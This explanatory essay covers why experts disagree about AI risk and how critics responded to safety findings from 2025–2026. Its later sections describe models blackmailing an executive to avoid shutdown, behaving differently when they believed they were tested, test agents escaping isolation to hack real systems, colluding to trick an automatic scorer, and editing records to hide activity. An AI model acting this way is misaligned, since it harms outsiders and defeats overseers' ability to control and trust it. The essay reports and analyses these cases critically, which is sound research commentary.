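Weatherall and O'Connor describe their work as "how possibly" modeling, which shows that distrust could produce factions but not that it produced any particular one. Their *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) found that groups can also split permanently when agents want to act like their neighbors. They give the example of Charles Maitland, a doctor in the early 1700s who had overseen a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey but was reluctant to perform one in front of his British colleagues. More evidence wouldn't have helped, because Maitland already knew the treatment worked.

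The simulated doctors are also all honest, which makes distrust look worse than it is. By contrast, in 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall cite earlier simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one agent is permanently biased, and the others do better if they can learn to discount that agent's reports.

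A LessWrong post, *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, reproduced the factions in a simulation with 200 agents and three questions. Weatherall and O'Connor say that distrusting people who disagree is defensible for an individual even though it harms the group. But the post argues that it is simply an error in this case, because the agents assume that those who disagree with them produce misleading evidence, when no agent does. This seems right, although real people often can't tell who is trustworthy. A commenter added that the agents aren't properly Bayesian, since they can reach different conclusions if the same results arrive in a different order.

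It is also unclear how often real people ignore each other completely. Guess and Coppock's participants shifted their views toward unwelcome evidence about the death penalty, which suggests that many people give such evidence at least some weight. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) used co-authorship among 4,564 authors to study the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research, but two researchers who never write together may still believe each other's results, so data on who works with whom can't settle the question for AI on its own.

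### What might bring the groups back together

If distrust is part of the problem, a source that both sides trust could help. O'Connor and Weatherall suggested that a neutral group of researchers review the evidence on Lyme disease. Something close to this happened in 2025, when an independent committee of 14 volunteer experts wrote the National Academies report *Charting a Path Toward New Treatments for Lyme Infection-Associated Chronic Illnesses*.

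The committee gave neither side everything it wanted. It found six treatment trials, five of them on extended antibiotics. According to the National Academies, these trials showed no sustained improvement in symptoms. The committee also found that the causes of the illness remain poorly understood. In the National Academies' announcement, it advised funders to look for treatments that ease symptoms without waiting for certainty about the cause. Doctors can support that advice even if they disagree about whether the infection persists.

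On a Canadian Lyme Disease Foundation podcast (2025), Nicole Malachowski, a patient on the panel, praised the National Academies' involvement. This is encouraging, but she helped write the report, so her praise is weak evidence that the patients who most distrust mainstream medicine will accept it.

In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 honest agents who exchange evidence and reason perfectly about it. When agents met others of all views, sharing more evidence brought the whole group to the truth. When they mostly met others who agreed with them, sharing more tended to split them into two opposed camps, because agents who had started with misleading evidence collected more of it from each other. Even then, sharing usually left the group somewhat better off than at the start. This suggests that publishing more studies about AI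 will do less good if boosters and skeptics each share only the studies that support their own side.

People could also change how they decide whom to trust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that if agents based trust on the question where they agreed most, adding more questions could bring them closer together. A booster and a skeptic who both think a certain benchmark is badly designed would then have a reason to listen to each other on other questions.

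Basing trust on the quality of someone's evidence would be better still. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others. That would exclude a tobacco committee, but could also exclude a pioneer like Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 he made student doctors in Vienna wash their hands, and deaths from childbed fever in his clinic fell sharply, but other physicians rejected the practice. Checking his method and repeating it would have been a better test than comparing his results with theirs.

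Repeating an experiment also helps in these simulations because even the most distrustful agents trust their own results. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the whole group would probably reach the truth much faster if agents who preferred the old action occasionally tried the new one. Jill, for example, could try the treatment on ten of her own patients instead of having to trust Ian's results.

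## What AI experts disagree about and what changes their minds

The simulated agents exchange results but never explain their reasons. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave 22 people eight weeks to explain theirs. They disagreed sharply about whether AI would destroy humanity, and most still did at the end. Their discussions, and a later analysis of podcast interviews, suggest that the dispute is mainly about what will happen and how to reason about events without precedent, and less about values.

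### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes its project as an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree and who settle in advance what would change their minds. Eleven participants were safety advocates, many of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The other eleven were skeptical of AI's dangers. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts.

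The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then argued on an online forum and in one-on-one video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median safety advocate spent 31.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the safety advocates' fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Six advocates lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

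Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap, since each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful, and thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

They disagreed much more about timing. The median safety advocate expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as the loss of half the population, the estimates were much closer, at 40% for the advocates and 30% for the skeptics.

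The skeptics didn't seem to care less about human survival than the safety advocates did. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". But the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The safety advocates started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Eight weeks of discussion did little to change these priors. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much motivated reasoning also contributed to the disagreement.

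### Which events would change their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They considered about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. Nearly all of these had a deadline of 2030.

The best question for narrowing the gap was about METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect on a typical pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a safety advocate they call Yael:

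| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Their combined forecast gave a 22% chance that testers would find the abilities, so on average the answer should close the gap between Blake and Yael by about one point, or 5%. But if testers did find the abilities, the two would end up further apart.

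The median skeptic would respond more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. The median advocate would stay at 25%, partly because some advocates would take the finding as a sign that testing works. By this measure, the skeptics would update more on the bad news, but the gap would barely narrow because their starting probability is so small.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median safety advocate would put the chance of extinction at 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, and at 32% if they didn't. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change in either case. But the median skeptic would move to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate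 rose to 5% or more, and the advocates would also change their estimates.

It can be reasonable to learn from a trusted person who changes their mind, since they may have seen new evidence. But the skeptics' indifference to the alignment researchers resembles O'Connor and Weatherall's simulation, in which one doctor can't influence another if their beliefs are too far apart.

The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030, and the median safety advocate gave only 10%. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, so at least one of the forecast events has already happened. Participants had expected such a success to change their estimates very little. It would put the median skeptic at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median advocate at 20% instead of about 24%.

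On another question, about AI's skill at forecasting, skeptics gave a probability of 19% and advocates 33%. A yes would double the median skeptic's estimate, but only to 0.2%. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the two were roughly equally accurate on the institute's own test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found professional forecasters ahead of the best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be chance.

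In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment, which is relevant to the METR question. The break-in doesn't settle the question, because testers would have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

### Facts, forecasts and values

The FRI project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of arguments, taken from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. DeepSeek and Claude each broke the guests' arguments into premises, and GPT-4.1 combined the results. The models labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.

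The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and searched for premises that couldn't both be true. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if another were resolved. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

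If every kind of premise were equally contentious, its share of the root disagreements would match its share of all premises. It did not:

| Kind of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
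| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Guests rarely disagreed about current facts when the topic was jobs, but almost a fifth of the root disagreements about extinction were over such facts. Disagreements about values were more common in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a genuine human relationship. There were few of these arguments, so the difference could be due to chance.

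The method has a weakness that is particularly important for values. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest had not stated, which the models filled in by assuming that the argument was coherent. More than 40% of the value judgments were of this kind. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but a plausible premise may still not be one the guest holds. Koçak and colleagues point out that FRI's participants, who had months of opportunity to reveal different values, also disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. (The project actually lasted two months, but the agreement between such different methods is reassuring.)

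The guests on one podcast also don't represent AI experts in general, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about motives. Their results are compatible with a good deal of motivated reasoning, because wishes can more easily influence a forecast about 2050 than a belief about a fact anyone can look up.

### Does learning more make people more worried?

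Safety advocates sometimes say that skeptics would worry if they knew the arguments. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides some support. Field asked 111 AI experts about concepts from safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

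This correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship program. FRI's skeptics had studied the arguments and could explain them, yet their median estimate stayed near 0.1%.

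*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) more directly tested the effect of hearing the arguments. It matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments.

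The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The effect depended on what people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
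| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups started with similar estimates, so a higher initial level of worry does not explain why the experts' estimates stayed about the same. The experts may have heard the arguments before, in which case the talk gave them little new evidence. But there were only ten experts, so the 20% who became less worried were two people.

The audience chose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was far more worried at the start than most AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5%. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The results show that a short event can change the views of interested newcomers, but not that their new views were more accurate. A good talk by a skeptic might have moved them the other way.

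### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored predictions from a 2022 tournament, from which the institute had recruited its skeptics. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to four AI results that later occurred, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate technology in general.

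Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest behind events over the previous 18 months. AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts from the two reviews were:

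| Forecasters | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad so soon | It did in July 2025 |
| Experts in the same tournament | 8.6% chance of the same result | The same |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
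| Over 1,000 published AI researchers | AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were especially poor. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that even in 2025, the median expert on a panel of 339 gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027.

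Todd judges company leaders generously. He says readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18, up to three times as long. *AI 2027* also predicted too much too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The leaders and *AI 2027* were both much closer than researchers who expected to wait until the 2050s.

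"Almost everyone underestimated it" is too broad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was 40% for FrontierMath in 2025, against an actual 40.7%, though it was 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so his conclusion supports his earlier view. That is a reason to check his numbers, but the biggest misses in the table are too large to be explained by his choice of examples.

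### What a bad forecast says about danger

Someone who underestimated AI's abilities has not necessarily underestimated its dangers. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance of extremely capable AI by some date and a 1% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe, which puts their estimate of the overall risk at 0.2%. If the skeptic becomes certain that the AI will arrive, that estimate rises fivefold, but only to 1%. To agree with the median safety advocate, the skeptic would also have to change their mind about how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe.

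How much skeptics should change their estimates depends on why they were skeptical. Several of FRI's skeptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to be dangerous enough to kill everyone. Since the group gave a 30% chance of some AI disaster within a thousand years, faster AI progress should move some of that risk into this century. Skeptics who argued that killing every last person would be difficult have less reason to change their estimates.

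A bad forecasting record can still count against the reasoning behind it. If a forecaster predicted both slow AI progress and a low risk of extinction because they assumed the world changes slowly, being wrong about AI progress weakens the case for a low extinction risk. It doesn't make the assumption useless, since simply predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters across all resolved questions in FRI's tournament.

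FRI also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy in the tournament and how worried they were about existential risks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the accuracy scores included questions about climate technology and weapons as well as AI, and someone who forecasts those other topics well may not understand AI.

People do revise their views of AI's abilities and importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers to a question about AI's impact by 2040 that FRI asked twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, experts from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public only from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI the most, changed their answers the most. Expecting a larger impact doesn't necessarily mean expecting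 a worse one, and about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

Rapid progress is strong evidence against the view that AI would remain weak. It does much less to settle the dispute between boosters and safety advocates, since both expected AI to become very capable. An impressive new mathematical proof by an AI would be about equally likely under either view, so it would barely favor one over the other.

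## Dismissal: safety findings called staged or marketing

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had eight weeks to examine each other's reasons, but critics often reject a company's alarming AI result within days, before anyone outside the company has checked it. Some attack the source, for example by saying the company profits from alarm. Others attack the set-up of the test or the wording of the report, and others accept the result but deny that it matters. Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 have gone on long enough for these objections to be compared with later evidence.

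### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in May 2025, in the document describing its tests of Claude Opus 4. The testers gave the model emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair.

In June Anthropic extended this to 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In the main scenario, a model handling email for an invented company discovered that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), Claude threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors about his affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 did so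 in about 80%.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This could mean that tests make models look safer than they would be in real use. But Anthropic didn't control which runs fell into which group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A model's statements about what it believes may also be unreliable.

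Analytics Vidhya's *AI Will Blackmail, Snitch, Even Kill For Its Hidden Agendas* (2025) clearly overclaims. The researchers had usually written the models' goals into their instructions, so the agendas were mostly not hidden, and a scenario with no harmless way out can't show what AI "will" do. The article also said that the models refrained from harm when they knew about the test. Claude usually did, but it still acted harmfully 6.5% of the time.

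The opposite reply was that the models were only playing a role in a story. David Sacks attacked both the set-up and the source, calling the study irresponsible and saying the researchers wanted a headline. People who take AI risk seriously made a much more careful version of the role-play objection.

### The comparison with ape language

In July 2025, 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, criticized research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend). Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This caused great excitement, but nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur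 by chance.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later documented the sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

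Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies lacked a proper control condition, which would show how a model behaves when the suspected cause is absent. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, nobody is alarmed when it wavers between the two. They argue that many scheming experiments also give a model two conflicting instructions, but with a more menacing story.

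Summerfield and colleagues also object to mentalistic language, words that imply beliefs and desires. Anthropic had described the blackmailing models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The performance also doesn't predict what the actor will do after the play.

Their main criticism of the blackmail study is that its scenario pushed the models toward blackmail, as Anthropic's supplementary materials admitted. This criticism is sound, and it makes the 96% rate almost useless for estimating how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. The dessert comparison is less damaging to this study, because Anthropic wanted to know whether safety training would stop a model from harming someone when harm served its goal, and a choice between desserts can't test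 that.

The comparison with actors isn't very reassuring either. An actor playing a blackmailer doesn't send the letter, but an AI agent with access to a real email account might. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a capacity for harm creates some risk, but they consider the risk smaller if the model only does what people tell it to.

Summerfield and colleagues also warn that AI safety researchers are prone to motivated reasoning, because most are worried about AI and many belong to the same tight-knit community. They treat this as a reason to improve the research methods rather than ignore the research. They also say that scheming may well be possible and that the risks deserve serious attention.

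By November 2025, people were using the blackmail results to argue about extinction. In the online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares listed them among six kinds of evidence that AI has "alien drives". Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that everything on the list was human behavior and was rare. That is a good answer to the claim about alien drives but a poor reason to disregard the experiment, because a model doesn't have to be alien to do harm, and rare behavior still happens often when millions of people use a system every day.

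### The model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could repair their own software first, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

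The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman concluded that superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". He wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organization could hack any major infrastructure system, which Anthropic had not claimed, although it had claimed a great deal.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, answered that AI models had been finding and exploiting weaknesses for years. On one well-known benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport considered this solid but incremental progress. He concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until someone verifies it independently.

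Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Mashable that Anthropic had left out how the model compared with existing security tools, how many of its findings were false alarms, and how much work human reviewers had done. Khlaaf also questioned whether the company was trying to attract investment. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering about two months later.

Khlaaf's questions about the missing figures were good regardless of Anthropic's motives. Thousands of findings are much less impressive if older tools would have found most of them, or if people had to throw out ten false alarms for each real one.

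Newport's evidence was weaker. He cited an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all found a weakness that Anthropic had advertised. But a commenter pointed out that AISLE, the company that ran the experiment, had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Mythos Preview had to find such faults in whole programs. AISLE had called its result an upper bound on what the small models could do alone. The commenter also noted that Newport had counted the experiment twice by separately citing the chief executive of Hugging Face, who was describing the same one.

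Newport also relied on Anthropic when it suited the argument, citing the company's claim that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 exploitable weaknesses as evidence that the ability wasn't new. A reader who almost entirely discounts what AI companies say should discount that claim too.

Independent tests soon followed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the model succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

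AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The journalist Tom Quinn took this to mean that the matter was unsettled. He was right about well-defended systems, but AISI had found a clear improvement over earlier models. In May, a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

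Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most useful review, because it separates two skills that both sides had treated as one. On about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models exploit a known weakness, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). On several older benchmarks, including the one Newport relied on, scores were too close to the maximum to show how large the improvement was.

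Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities weren't "just 'hype'", although its advantage in finding weaknesses was unclear. Among 21 major organizations, the number of serious weaknesses reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But these organizations had also begun spending far more on looking for weaknesses, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding weaknesses than earlier tools.

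These tests can't show why Anthropic held the model back, since a company can profit from a true warning. Anthropic's later release of a model of the same class, Fable 5, doesn't show this either. Fable 5 became public on June 9, just over a week after Anthropic filed for the share offering, and Fortune (2026) noted the timing. Fable 5 had filters to block hacking, so its release is weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without them in April. A skeptic could still take the release as proof that the danger had never been real.

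### Tests that reached real systems

That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real outsiders during cybersecurity tests. In every case, the testers had given the agents a hacking task and removed or reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI meant its agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents'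 most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

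The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code for a public software project. The person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The three cases differ in ways that the headlines mostly ignored:

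| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Outcome | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Models entered several organizations' systems | The most serious attempts failed |
| Hiding what they did | Agents tried to disguise their cheating | None found | One agent edited earlier activity to look harmless |
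| Apparent purpose | Passing the test, and for some agents helping the group | Passing the test | Passing the test |

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) is typical of the first headlines, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* followed in August. Most of these agents were still trying to complete their task, though by means that nobody had authorized, whereas the word "rogue" suggests a machine that has abandoned its task for purposes of its own.

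Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR investigation, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes this and finds it alarming. Cotra had seen the evidence and was surprised by how many agents had cooperated. But nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover, so she was expressing alarm with the figure, not reporting a finding of the investigation.

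### Rogue agents or bad security?

The most common serious reply was that people, not the AI, were at fault. In July Newport wrote that a hacking system at Hugging Face had done what its makers built it to do, and that there had been no "rogue" agent. Newport thought the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness and that nothing "fundamentally surprising or scary" had happened.

Newport was right about the sloppiness. OpenAI later admitted that one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant that activity was. The test also encouraged desperate measures, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were in that unsolved group.

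Newport wrote before the investigators published and, like many people at first, assumed that the agents had broken in to steal the answers. But the agents had worked out a general way to cheat within hours, and most already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would catch them. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated had organized themselves to do this, which is hard to call unsurprising.

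In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, the security specialist Zack Korman (2026) makes a similar argument about an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorized access on June 18 to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the government about the incident on September 10, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. Korman considers it a mundane security failure and blames "doomers" for caring about alignment at the expense of ordinary controls.

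Ordinary controls would have helped. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a gap in security explains only how a model could reach a real system, not why it attacked one. If the set-up explained everything, different models in the same set-up should behave alike. In AISI's tests, however, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, but the difference is large.

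The best evidence on this question comes from Anthropic, which changed its mind about its own incidents. In July it had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model as an agent). The models had referred to the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took those statements at face value.

On September 9, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. Its researchers had edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue from there. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers had also shown individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the same model, which were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model had been while trying to complete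 its task.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified its actions. That resembles Kunda's account of how people reason when they want a particular answer. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks, so calling the model "rogue" would still be misleading. When it re-created the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

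Anthropic admitted that it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. A year earlier, Summerfield and colleagues had similarly warned against treating a model's written reasoning as its actual thoughts. The warning also applies to the blackmail study, where the rates of 55.1% and 6.5% depend on what Claude wrote about its situation. Skeptics had used this point to argue that researchers were exaggerating the danger, but in this case taking it seriously made the finding more worrying.

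### What the objections were worth

Attacks on the source were most useful when there was no other evidence. In early April 2026, readers had little besides Anthropic's word for what Mythos Preview could do, and a company about to sell shares might well exaggerate. By June they had AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review, so Anthropic's motives mattered much less.

The claim that the Hugging Face attack was a stunt was weak from the start. Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI did. A hoax would have needed Hugging Face's help, and later help from METR and Redwood. AISI is also harder to accuse of marketing, because it has no model to sell and 12 of its researchers had criticized exaggerated claims about scheming the year before. Even so, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered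 whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI does have some interest in AI risk being seen as important, since its job is to study that risk.

Some critics who called the OpenAI announcement "marketing" were accusing the company of putting a favorable spin on a real and serious attack. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed the seriousness of what had happened. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said the announcement was a publicity exercise first and an apology second, and that the real story was OpenAI's recklessness. A reader who sees only the word "marketing" could easily mistake them for people who think nothing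 happened.

The security company Kudelski Security reasonably said at the time that the lack of detail invited suspicion, but it didn't claim that the incident was a stunt. OpenAI supplied much of the missing detail in August. It also gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, though their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behavior, and nearly all the data covered a single week in July.

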